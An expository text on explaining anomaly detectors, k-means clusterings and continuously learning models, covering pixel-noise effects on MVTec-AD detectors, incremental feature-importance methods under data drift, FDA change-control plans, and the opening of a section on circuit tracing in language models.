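An anomaly detector learns from normal cases and gives each new case a score for how unusual it is. Factories use such detectors because defects are often too rare and too varied to collect examples of every kind. A clustering model sorts cases into groups that nobody defined in advance. It is easier to ask which variables drove a single score or group assignment than which drove an embedding. But many of these models measure distances, and every input variable contributes to a distance, so differences in thousands of irrelevant variables can together outweigh the one difference that matters.

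### When noise outweighs a defect

A very simple detector compares a photograph *x* of a new product with a photograph *u* of a good one and adds up the squared differences between their pixels:

$$\sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2$$

Suppose 1,000 pixels each differ by 0.1 because of noise, and one more differs by 2 because of a scratch. The squared differences add up to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for the noise and 4 for the scratch, so noise accounts for 71% of the score of 14.

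Attribution is easy here. With *u* as the reference input, each pixel's attribution is its squared difference, and the attributions add up to the score. But on a heatmap the scratch would be 400 times as bright as any noisy pixel, so a viewer would probably conclude that the detector relies on the scratch.

The detector works as long as the noise stays the same. Good products score 10 and scratched ones 14, so a threshold of 12 separates them. If the differences caused by noise grow from 0.1 to 0.12, good products score 14.4 and set off the alarm. Less noise is also a problem. The differences come from noise in both photographs, so if only the new photographs become clean, noise adds about 5 to the score instead of 10. A scratched product then scores 9 and passes inspection. BIFOLD warns that either an increase or a decrease in noise can make a detector fail.

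Raising the differences to a higher power reduces the influence of faint noise:

| Power | Contribution of noise | Contribution of scratch | Scratch's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 16 | 99% |

However, a faint stain that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 contributes exactly as much as the noise, whatever exponent is used. The detector has no information about whether the stain or the noise matters to the factory.

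### Detectors for industrial inspection

The study that found CLIP's reliance on text also tested anomaly detectors. Kauffmann and colleagues used MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, such as bottles and wood. The training photographs show only good items. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, stores these photographs and scores a new one by its distance to the most similar of them:

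$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\Bigr)$$

Here *N* is the number of stored photographs *u*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The larger γ is, the more the score depends on the nearest photograph alone.

D2Neighbors did surprisingly well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, with F1 scores of 0.90 or more. The F1 score combines the share of defects a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

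To explain the scores, the team used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides each score among the stored photographs, mostly the nearest ones, and then among the pixels. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background.

The team then also divided the scores by level of detail. Two neighbouring pixels that differ from the stored photograph by 3 and 1 contribute 3² + 1² = 10 to the score. One can replace these differences with (3 + 1)/√2, which measures what the two pixels have in common, and (3 − 1)/√2, which measures the contrast between them. Their squares are 8 and 2, which also add up to 10. The total stays the same because this replacement is a rotation, and rotations preserve distances, as they did for embeddings. A larger rotation, the discrete cosine transform, separates a whole photograph into levels of detail, like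 the filters used on the chest X-rays, but without changing the score.

The real defects showed up mostly at the middle levels. At the finest level, the score came from details such as wood grain, individual toothbrush bristles and the printing on a capsule, which are not usually defects.

If the detector relied on fine detail, removing that detail should affect its alarms. The team had originally shrunk the photographs with a crude method that keeps some pixels and drops the rest, which leaves a lot of noise. They then shrank the test photographs with a better method that smooths the transitions between pixels, and left the stored photographs as they were. In a separate experiment, they blurred all the photographs, including those used for training.

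| Detector | F1, original photographs | F1, smoother photographs | F1, smoother photographs, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, power 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, power 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, power 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With squared differences, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. Wood was affected most, and its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Higher powers helped, but much less than in the scratch example, probably because real "noise" includes features such as wood grain, which can differ from a stored photograph as strongly as a defect does.

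PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, uses a pretrained network to compute features for each patch of a photograph, compares every patch with stored patches from good products, and takes the largest distance as the score. Small differences all over the photograph therefore can't add up as they do in D2Neighbors. PatchCore's F1 fell by 0.04 or less for four of the products, but from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes.

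Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin bent hairs that mark a defective toothbrush. That can't be the whole explanation, because PatchCore scored 0.98 on smoothed toothbrushes with the blur, which should weaken the hairs even more. The mismatch between noisy stored photographs and smooth new ones may have mattered more than the lost detail.

The blur is an easy fix, but it would presumably hide any defect as fine as the noise. The team also chose the five products because D2Neighbors did well on them, so those products may not be typical. A factory that noticed the change could instead reset the threshold. In the scratch example, a threshold of 7 would separate the new scores of 5 and 9. Some detectors adjust continuously in this way, which causes other problems.

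Newer detectors also rely on distances to stored patches. *AnomalyDINO* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.993 and 0.995 on MVTec-AD, depending on the resolution. It also states that the method can be expected to find only anomalies in regions that look particularly different from the stored patches. The earlier success of D2Neighbors shows that a high AUC on MVTec-AD doesn't establish which level of detail the score comes from.

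### Blaming the model or the data

Shortcuts in supervised models usually come from the data, but members of the same team argued earlier that anomaly detectors are different. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of detector on MVTec-AD and on altered pictures of handwritten digits.

The first, kernel density estimation, works much like D2Neighbors. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Its score is the squared difference between the picture and the reconstruction, which should be larger for pictures unlike its training data. The third, a deep one-class model, measures how far a picture's learned features are from a fixed point.

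For each kind of product, the team measured how well a detector's heatmaps matched the marked defects, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted this from its AUC. A large difference means that the detector found the defective items but mostly for the wrong reasons. These were the products with the largest difference for each detector:

| Detector | Product | AUC | Match between heatmap and defect |
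|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 0.96 | 0.20 |

With many input variables, the distances between randomly chosen pictures become nearly equal. The kernel density estimation score for a wooden board is then approximately its squared distance from the average picture, plus a constant, and no longer depends on a comparison with the most similar boards. Averaging many boards removes most of the grain, so each new board's grain counts as an anomaly and can outweigh a few small holes. More training photographs would not help, because they would only make the average smoother.

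In a photograph of a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder reproduced the contamination better than the fine but normal detail around the rim, so most of the anomaly score came from the rim. The deep one-class model missed anything its learned features did not capture. For an open zipper, it responded more to the edge of the fabric than to the opening.

The three detectors made different mistakes on the same photographs, which is good evidence that a detector's structure matters. Kauffmann and colleagues also point out that supervised networks learn to filter out noisy levels of detail. Labels make this possible because training can correct the errors a network makes when it responds to noise. A detector trained only on normal pictures has no such errors to learn from.

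The model's structure makes it vulnerable to irrelevant detail, but the data determine how much of that detail there is. The crude resizing put much of the noise into the photographs, and D2Neighbors failed only when the resizing changed.

The measure of how well a heatmap matches a defect also has a blind spot. It is a cosine similarity, which gives little weight to small attributions even when there are many of them. In the example of the scratch, the similarity between the heatmap and the defect would be

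$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 1{,}000 \times 0.01^2}} \approx 0.997$$

This is almost a perfect match, although noise makes up 71% of the score.

As a partial remedy, the 2020 paper puts the three detectors' scores on the same scale and averages them. The combined detector had a lower AUC than the deep one-class model alone, but its heatmaps overlapped with the true defects more often.

### Rewriting a clustering as a network

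One of the best-known clustering methods, *k*-means, also groups cases by distance. It places *k* centres to make the sum of squared distances between cases and their nearest centres as small as it can. Each case belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, showed that one can rewrite such a clustering as a neural network without retraining anything. The network gives the same answers, and methods for explaining networks then apply to it. The key step is to subtract two squared distances. If *c* is the centre of the case's own cluster and *d* is another centre, then

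$$\begin{aligned}\lVert x-d\rVert^2-\lVert x-c\rVert^2 &= \bigl(\lVert x\rVert^2-2d\cdot x+\lVert d\rVert^2\bigr)-\bigl(\lVert x\rVert^2-2c\cdot x+\lVert c\rVert^2\bigr)\\ &= 2(c-d)\cdot x+\lVert d\rVert^2-\lVert c\rVert^2\end{aligned}$$

The squares of the input variables appear in both distances and cancel out, leaving a scorecard with one weight for each variable and a constant. The scorecard's total is the margin by which the case is closer to *c* than to *d*.

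For example, if the centres are *c* = (4, 1) and *d* = (0, 0), the case *x* = (3, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from *c* and 10 from *d*, so the margin is 9. The scorecard, 8*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 17, gives the same result: 24 + 2 − 17 = 9.

A natural reference input is the midpoint between the centres, (2, 0.5), where the margin is zero. The first variable is 1 above the midpoint and has a weight of 8, so its attribution is 8. The second is 0.5 above and has a weight of 2, so its attribution is 1. With two clusters, these are also the Shapley values for that reference. Each attribution equals the squared distance from *d* minus the squared distance from *c* on that variable alone, which is 9 − 1 = 8 for the first and 1 − 0 = 1 for the second.

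In the first version of their paper, Kauffmann and colleagues' simplest rule used an input of zeros as the reference. With that reference, the two variables would get 24 and 2, and the remaining −17 would be assigned to neither. The midpoint is a better reference for explaining why a case is in one cluster and not the other.

The attributions also depend on the units. If the second variable were a length in centimetres and someone converted it to millimetres, the centres would become (4, 10) and (0, 0) and the case (3, 10). The attributions would then be 8 and 100, making the second variable the main reason for the assignment. Users often rescale variables before clustering to avoid this, but they still have to choose the scale.

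### More than two clusters

With more clusters, the network's first layer computes one margin for each competing centre, and its second layer takes the smallest. The case belongs to the cluster if even this smallest margin is positive. An attribution must then divide the result among the competitors before dividing it among the variables. Kauffmann and colleagues give competitor *k*, whose margin is *h*<sub>*k*</sub>, the share

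$$\frac{e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta h_j}}$$

so that closer competitors count more. The constant β controls how much more.

Suppose there is a third centre at (4, 5). The case (3, 1) has a margin of 16 over this centre, all due to the second variable, so the smallest margin is still 9.

| Choice of β | Attribution of first variable | Attribution of second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (only the nearest competitor counts) | 8 | 1 |
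| 1/9 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 (all competitors count equally) | 4 | 5 |

The choice of β can therefore change which variable ranks first. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend setting it to 1 divided by the average margin in the data, which would give the middle row if that average were 9. In their tests, this setting came close to the best one. They filled in a case's variables in order of attribution and recorded how soon the case joined the right cluster. On a wine data set, their method scored 87.2 out of 100, while integrated gradients scored 85.9 and a random order scored 78.4.

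The same approach works when *k*-means runs on the embeddings of a deep network. The two clustering layers go on top of the network, and relevance propagation continues down to the pixels or words. But the network beneath them is not a scorecard, so the exact division that worked for two centres is no longer possible.

### Clusters built from small decision trees

Another approach is to restrict the clustering so that people can read it directly. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a decision tree with one leaf for each cluster, and each split compares a single variable with a threshold. With five clusters, at most four comparisons explain why a case is in its cluster, even if the data have thousands of variables.

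With the centres (4, 1) and (0, 0), *k*-means separates the clusters along a slanted line that depends on both variables. A decision tree with two leaves can use only one variable, so it might put every case with a first variable above 2 in the cluster around (4, 1). It would then assign the case (2.1, 0) to (4, 1), at a squared distance of 4.61, although (0, 0) is closer, at 4.41. The simpler rule therefore increases the squared distance for this case by 0.2.

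Dasgupta and colleagues worked out how large the total of squared distances can become when a tree of thresholds defines the clusters. For two clusters, the best single threshold gives at most four times the lowest possible total. For some data sets with many variables, even the best threshold gives almost three times the lowest total. For *k* clusters, their algorithm builds a tree whose total is at most a multiple of the lowest possible, and that multiple grows in proportion to *k*². They also found data for which every such tree has a total that exceeds the lowest by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *k*. These are worst cases, and a tree may do much better on ordinary data.

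The obvious way to build a tree, running *k*-means and then training a standard decision tree to predict the clusters, can fail badly. Suppose there are 500 points near (−2, 0), 500 near (2, 0), and one point each at (−2, *v*) and (2, *v*), where *v* is very large. The best three clusters are the two large groups and the distant pair. But a standard tree first separates left from right, because this sorts the most points correctly. This splits the pair, and with only one more split available, at least one distant point must share a cluster with a large group. The sum of squared distances to the cluster centres then grows without limit as *v* increases. The algorithm from Dasgupta and colleagues instead chooses thresholds that separate as few points as possible from their original centres, so it splits off the distant pair first.

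Two later papers, *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) and *Almost Tight Approximation Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021), present algorithms with guarantees closer to the best possible. The second paper's method also starts from the centres of an ordinary clustering.

A decision tree that defines the clusters explains them faithfully, because no other model produced them. But if a company already uses *k*-means, a tree fitted to its clusters explains a slightly different grouping. Trees are also readable only if their variables are meaningful to the reader, so they would be little help when the variables are pixels.

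### Why attribution can't show that a cluster is real

When *k*-means is set to find two clusters, it returns two, whether or not the data contain any groups. Suppose a single variable is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The centres are then 0.25 and 0.75. For a case at 0.9, the margin between the squared distances to the two centres is 0.4225 − 0.0225 = 0.4, all of it due to the one variable. Now suppose that in another data set, half of the cases are close to 0.25 and half are close to 0.75, with nothing in between. The centres are the same, so the attribution for a case at 0.9 is also the same.

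The attributions depend on the case and the centres, but not on how many other cases lie between the clusters. They correctly explain the assignment in both data sets, so one can't use them to distinguish the two. That requires looking at the data, where 20% of cases lie between 0.4 and 0.6 in the first set and none do in the second.

Common checks measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, or test whether they reappear in a new sample. Kauffmann and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that such checks assume a particular distance measure, so they can't show whether it was the right one. Clusters can also reappear without being real groups, since new samples of the evenly spread variable would again give centres near 0.25 and 0.75.

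Reasonable clusters can match existing labels poorly, since the labels may record a different grouping. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 internet newsgroups and compared the result with the groups where people had posted them. The agreement was only 32%, on a scale where random clusters score about 0% and a perfect match scores 100%. The team then looked at which words had determined the assignments, and found that two messages from different newsgroups were in the same cluster because of words such as "version", "DOS" and "windows", which seems reasonable.

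In another pair, one message discussed the motion of Mercury and the other compared morals to physical objects. They were grouped because of words like "Einstein" and "atoms". Kauffmann and colleagues consider this a meaningful similarity too, but someone sorting messages by topic might call it a mistake. The attributions identify the words behind the grouping, but a person has to decide whether those words are a good reason for it. A few selected pairs also can't show whether the rest of the clustering makes sense.

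A well-separated cluster can still be useless for the intended task. When Kauffmann and colleagues plotted PubMedCLIP's embeddings of the COVID-19 X-rays, the images grouped more by the collection they came from than by disease.

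## Models that keep learning from a data stream

The models discussed so far stopped changing when their training ended. Others keep learning while in use, for example to forecast electricity prices, detect fraud or monitor machines. Such a model may change with every new observation, so it may already be different by the time someone finishes explaining it. A correct explanation of an earlier decision may therefore be wrong about the version now running.

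### Online learning and drift

In online learning, a model processes observations one at a time. It makes a prediction, receives the correct answer, adjusts its parameters slightly and usually discards the observation. Wette and Heinrichs (2024), in *OML-AD*, describe a common procedure called online gradient descent:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the error on the newest observation, and η is the step size. Suppose a model predicts a price as *w* times demand, with *w* = 2. Demand is 3, so the model predicts 6, but the price turns out to be 7. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 7) × 3 = −6, so a step size of 0.01 raises *w* to 2.06, and the next prediction comes from a different model. Later updates gradually overwrite what the model learned earlier.

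Online models have to cope with drift, which can affect two different things. The probability of seeing inputs *x* together with a correct answer *y* is

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

A change in the distribution of the inputs is called virtual drift, and a change in the relationship between the inputs and the output is called real drift (*Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, 2026). A hot summer is virtual drift for a model that forecasts electricity use from the temperature and the day of the week. The inputs are unusual, but people may still use as much electricity at a given temperature as before. A lockdown is real drift because electricity use changes even at the same temperature on the same weekday. Either kind of drift can be sudden or gradual, and old conditions can return.

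### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable. It is the increase in average error after shuffling the variable's values among the cases and leaving everything else unchanged.

*Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) works out an exact case using simulated loan applications. Each application has nine variables, but only age and salary determine its class. Ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and salaries from 20,000 to 150,000. Applicants are in class A if they are under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000, are 40 to 59 and earn 75,000 to 125,000, or are older and earn 25,000 to 75,000. Each of these salary ranges covers 50,000 of the full 130,000, so at every age, 5/13 of applicants are in class A.

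Suppose a model has learned this rule perfectly. Shuffling the salaries gives each applicant a random new one, and the model makes a mistake if only one of the old and new salaries is in the range for that age. This happens with probability 2 × 5/13 × 8/13, so salary has an importance of about 0.47. A similar calculation gives 0.34 for age, and the other seven variables get zero.

Permutation importance measures the change in a model's error when a variable is shuffled, so it can miss a variable that affects the output. For example, if a model adds a random number to each prediction, shuffling those numbers changes the outputs but not the average error, so their permutation importance is zero.

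The result also needs a correction, because a random shuffle of *N* cases leaves each case with its own value one time in *N*, and that case's error does not rise. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that multiplying the result by *N*/(*N* − 1) removes this bias. With only two cases, half of all shuffles change nothing, so the correction doubles the result.

### Updating the importance with each observation

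Shuffling requires a complete data set, which a stream never provides. iPFI instead makes one small measurement whenever an observation arrives. It replaces the value of variable *j* in the new observation *x*<sub>*t*</sub> with the value from an earlier observation *x*<sub>*s*</sub>, and calculates how much the current model *h*<sub>*t*</sub> gets worse:

$$\lambda_t = \bigl|h_t\bigl(x_t \text{ with } x_s^{(j)}\bigr) - y_t\bigr| - \bigl|h_t(x_t) - y_t\bigr|$$

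It then updates a running average, in which the new measurement has the weight α:

$$\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_t$$

The running average lags behind sudden changes. If the true importance jumps to a new level, the average covers a share 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup> of the jump after *n* observations. With α = 0.01, it takes 69 observations to cover half. A larger α makes the average react sooner but also makes it noisier, because it depends on fewer measurements. If the measurements are independent, the standard deviation of the average is √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single measurement.

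| Weight α | Observations to cover half of a jump | Observations to cover 90% | Noise, compared with a single measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 23% |

Fumagalli and colleagues found values from 0.001 to 0.01 reasonable. The full delay is longer than the table shows because the model also takes time to adapt.

During the delay, the average combines measurements of many versions of the model and may not describe any of them. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is small if the versions give similar outputs, both for real observations and for those with a replaced value. But the proof assumes that the data do not drift, so it gives little reason to expect a small bias just after a sudden change.

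To test iPFI under drift, the team simulated a stream of 20,000 loan applications under a rule based on education and age. Halfway through, they exchanged the values in those two columns with the values in the columns for car and salary. The model, an online random forest, adapted, and the importance moved to car and salary. The team compared iPFI with ordinary permutation importance recalculated for successive blocks of data, and added up the differences across variables:

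| Weight α | Median error before the swap | Median error after | Error exceeded a quarter of the time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.046 |

The smaller weight was more accurate when nothing was changing, and the larger one made fewer big errors after the swap. The paper describes iPFI's response as instant, but its main results use a weight of 0.001, which takes hundreds of observations to reflect half of a jump.

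The accuracy of iPFI also depends on which earlier observations supply the replacement values. The team tested this on 45,312 records from the electricity market in New South Wales, with a model that predicts whether the price will rise or fall. After 20,000 records, they swapped the most important variable's values with those of another variable. When iPFI was equally likely to draw replacements from any earlier observation, its median error after the swap was 0.353. When it was more likely to draw recent ones, the error was 0.037. Replacement values from before the swap produced combinations that no longer occurred in the data.

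iPFI favours recent observations by keeping a small store in which each new observation replaces a randomly chosen old one. In a store of 100 observations, new ones replace about half of the contents within 69 steps.

### Shared credit and the shape of an effect

In the loan example, the importances of salary and age add up to 0.82, but shuffling both variables raises the error by only 0.47. Once the salaries are shuffled, shuffling the ages doesn't raise the error any further. Separate permutation scores therefore can't be read as shares of the model's performance.

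*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) solves this with Shapley values. It measures how much lower the model's error is than that of a model that always predicts the average output, and divides this reduction among the variables. With squared error and the perfect loan model, revealing salary first accounts for 28% of the reduction, and age then adds the other 72%. Revealing age first does not reduce the error, because the share in class A is the same at every age, so salary then adds 100%. Averaging the two orders gives salary 64% and age 36%. Like iPFI, iSAGE estimates these values with a running average.

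Another method is to recalculate the values for a window of recent observations. But just after real drift, this method tests the new model on observations whose correct answers follow the old rule. Muschalik and colleagues compared it with iSAGE on artificial streams with known importances. With frequent changes and a window of 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was 0.420 for the window method and 0.038 for iSAGE, although the window method ran the model 20 times as often. In some cases, however, the window method reached the new values sooner.

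iSAGE also has to replace missing values either independently or conditionally, as SHAP does for a credit refusal. In another loan simulation, applicants who earn more than 75,000 receive no commission. Commission has no direct effect on the class, but the model had learned to use it anyway. Independent replacement revealed this, while conditional replacement gave commission almost no credit because salary already carries the same information.

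In the original electricity data, the price in the neighbouring state of Victoria is missing for roughly the first 20,000 records. iSAGE showed that the model began to use this price once it appeared, a change that the model's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

A single importance score doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the output. *iPDP* (2023), by the same group, uses partial dependence plots to track how the output changes with the variable. To draw one, a program sets the variable to the same value in every case and averages the model's outputs, then repeats this for other values. iPDP calculates one curve for each new observation and keeps a running average of the curves. It also updates the range of the variable's values on the plot, because virtual drift can change that range even when the model stays the same.

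In one simulation, a variable's effect switched from positive to negative after 20,000 observations. iPDP showed the reversal, but iPFI could not. In the electricity data, the curve for Victoria's price was flat at first, later U-shaped, and by the end closer to a straight line over a wider range of prices.

These curves can be misleading during a change. Suppose the output used to rise by 1 for every unit of a variable and now falls by 0.5. If each new observation has a weight of 0.01, the old slope still makes up a third of the average after about 109 observations. The average slope is then 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0, so the variable appears to have no effect, although it affected the output both before and after the change.

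### Detectors that adapt without labels

Permutation importance requires labels, which an anomaly detector in a factory may never receive. Some models can use the data itself instead. *OML-AD* forecasts the next value in a series and treats a large forecast error as an anomaly, so the actual value serves as the label. An autoencoder can use its own input, because its task is to reconstruct it. Muschalik and colleagues trained an autoencoder online on data from simulated water-pressure sensors and used iSAGE to divide its reconstruction error among the sensors. After one sensor failed, its share of the error stood out from the others.

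With these substitutes, a variable's importance depends on how much it helps forecast or reconstruct the data, so importance does not show whether the detector's alarms are correct.

Another option is to measure changes in the anomaly score itself. Paupério, Risca and colleagues (2025) did this for a loom in *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams*, using an online isolation forest. The forest splits the data at random thresholds, and a reading that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high score. As old readings leave a moving window, the forest removes splits that are no longer needed.

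The team varied each of nine electrical measurements in turn and kept a running average of the resulting curves. They defined a measurement's importance as the amount by which individual curves deviated from this average. A strong effect that never changes may therefore get a low score, so the method is better suited to spotting unusual effects than to ranking large ones. The importance of three measurements jumped whenever the loom's raw material changed, and at four other times. The curves suggested motor stress in two of those four cases, but these are early results and the paper does not confirm any faults. The jumps when the material changed show that importance can change without a fault.

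*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors and approximates their joint score with readable rules about the sensors. Analysts can adjust these rules. The test data contained 260,000 events but only three anomalous episodes, too few to establish how reliable the rules are. The rules also need updating as the detectors change.

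A detector may detect anomalies well without being able to identify the variables responsible. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) tested three detectors that performed well on time series and that scored each variable separately. The scores were hardly better than chance at locating the anomalous variables, and they did worst on anomalies that affected an average of only 4 or 12 variables.

Detectors that adapt can also come to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a detector forecasts a machine's temperature with a running average that gives each new reading a weight of 0.01, and sounds an alarm when a reading is more than 15 degrees above the forecast. The machine has long run at 60 degrees, then jumps to 80 and stays there. The first reading of 80 sets off the alarm. After 69 such readings, the forecast has risen to 70, so a reading of 80 is only 10 degrees above it and no longer sets off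 the alarm. An engineer who ran the first reading of 80 through the updated detector would find no reason for the original alarm.

A slow fault may never set off the alarm. If the temperature rises by 0.1 degrees per reading, the forecast eventually stays about 10 degrees behind it, however hot the machine gets.

### Changed data or a changed model

An explanation can change even if the model does not. Take the lender's scorecard, 3*a* + 2*b*, and an applicant with four years in the job and one repaid loan. Last year's typical applicant had *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, and this year's has *a* = 6 and *b* = 2. Suppose the lender also changes the scorecard to 2*a* + 4*b*. The attributions for the same applicant are then:

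| Scorecard | Typical applicant | Years in job | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's | 0 | −4 |
| Last year's | This year's | −6 | −2 |
| This year's | Last year's | 0 | −8 |
| This year's | This year's | −4 | −4 |

The attribution for years in the job fell from 0 to −4, but the first and last rows alone do not show why. The middle rows separate the effects of the new typical applicant and the new scorecard, but the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. If the typical applicant changes first, the attribution falls by 6, and the new scorecard then raises it by 2. If the scorecard changes first, the attribution stays at 0, and the new typical applicant then lowers it by 4. Averaging each effect over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives a single answer.

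Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, made this kind of separation for a fraud detector trained without labels, an isolation forest with 376 variables describing card transactions. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the data and divided the rest into four periods. Between 54% and 70% of the variables had significantly different distributions in the later periods, but tests found no change in how the variables related to fraud. As far as the tests could detect, this was virtual drift.

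To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five variables it ranked highest with their median values from the training period and measured how much the anomaly score changed. With the original forest, the score changed by 3.5% in the first period and 3.2% in the last. The model was fixed, so the decline must have come from the data, though part of it may reflect the growing age of the medians.

Ozechi then used the original forest to explain the new transactions and tested those explanations on forests retrained with the data up to each period. The original forest's top five variables moved the retrained forests' scores 72% to 77% as far as the retrained forests' own top five did, compared with about 5% for random variables.

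The gap did not widen over the four periods, so drift may not be its main cause. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, and retraining can change a ranking even when the data stay the same, as it did for credit models. Ozechi does not report a comparison of two forests trained on the same data, which would show how much of the gap comes from retraining alone. Even the best five variables moved the scores by only about 4%, so a list of five leaves out most of what determined the scores.

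In other models, the ranking hardly changes. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) updated an industrial model that predicts flue gas pressure. Both the data and their relation to the correct answer had drifted, but the SHAP ranking stayed nearly the same, and one air temperature always ranked first. The updates built on the existing model, which may have helped preserve the order.

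Measuring relevance without a model can help separate the two causes. In *Online Feature Screening for Data Streams with Concept Drift*, Wang and Barbu (2021) score each variable directly from recent labelled data, for instance by how much its mean differs between two classes. If this score changes but the variable's importance to the model does not, the model may not have adapted to the new data yet. However, scoring variables one at a time misses those that matter only in combination with others.

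Some systems recalculate explanations that are slow to compute only when they detect drift. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) uses SHAP after detecting drift and otherwise uses a faster measure taken from the structure of the model's decision trees. It detects drift by comparing each variable's distribution in successive batches of data. This comparison can miss real drift that leaves those distributions unchanged, and the faster measure is least reliable when the model is out of date.

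### Explaining a past decision

To explain a past decision, an auditor needs the model version that made it, the reference data in use that day, and the exact inputs the model received, after any rescaling or filling in of missing values. The auditor also needs the decision threshold, because a lender or factory may have changed it without changing the model. If the explanation method uses random samples, recording its settings and random seed lets the auditor reproduce the result.

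Saving every version of an online model may take too much storage. A company could instead save one version a day and log every later observation in order, including when each correct answer arrived. Repeating the updates would then recover the version from any moment, if the company also kept the software and any random choices made during learning. This approach requires keeping data that online systems normally discard, which may conflict with privacy rules.

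The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a model in a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan must describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews it together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025 to update a version from December 2024.

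The plan's testing protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, Healthcare Dive notes, and the FDA has already approved such plans in all three of its main review routes for devices.

Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, adds that a plan should state how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply everywhere or only locally. The guidance is not binding, but a change outside the approved plan generally requires a new application.

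When a device's model is updated locally, two hospitals may have the same device but different versions of the model. The approved update plan shows which changes were allowed. To find out why the device flagged a particular patient's scan, an auditor also needs the scan and the version that hospital was running at the time.

The FDA's broader recommendations on managing AI devices throughout their use, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), were still a draft marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority list of its guidance agenda.

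## Tracing the answers of a language model

A language model such as Claude usually stays fixed while people use it, so its developer can run the same version on the same text again. Its answers are still hard to explain, because knowing which input variables matter does not show how the model used them. If a model correctly answers 36 + 59, all four digits matter, since changing any of them should change the answer. But that would be true whether the model carried a 1, had memorised the sum or did something else.

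In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published two papers on tracing the steps between a model's input and its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding circuits, which are groups of connected learned features that together produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

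### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every possible next token. Their attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP layers between them process each position separately, with units much like those in a rectifier network. Many of these units respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a model by finding out what each unit responds to.

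The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept by a combination of units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives an example in which units 1 and 2 mean "cat", units 1 and 3 mean "chair", and units 2 and 3 mean "bread". Unit 1 responds to both cats and chairs. Three units form only three pairs, so using pairs offers no advantage, but 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs.

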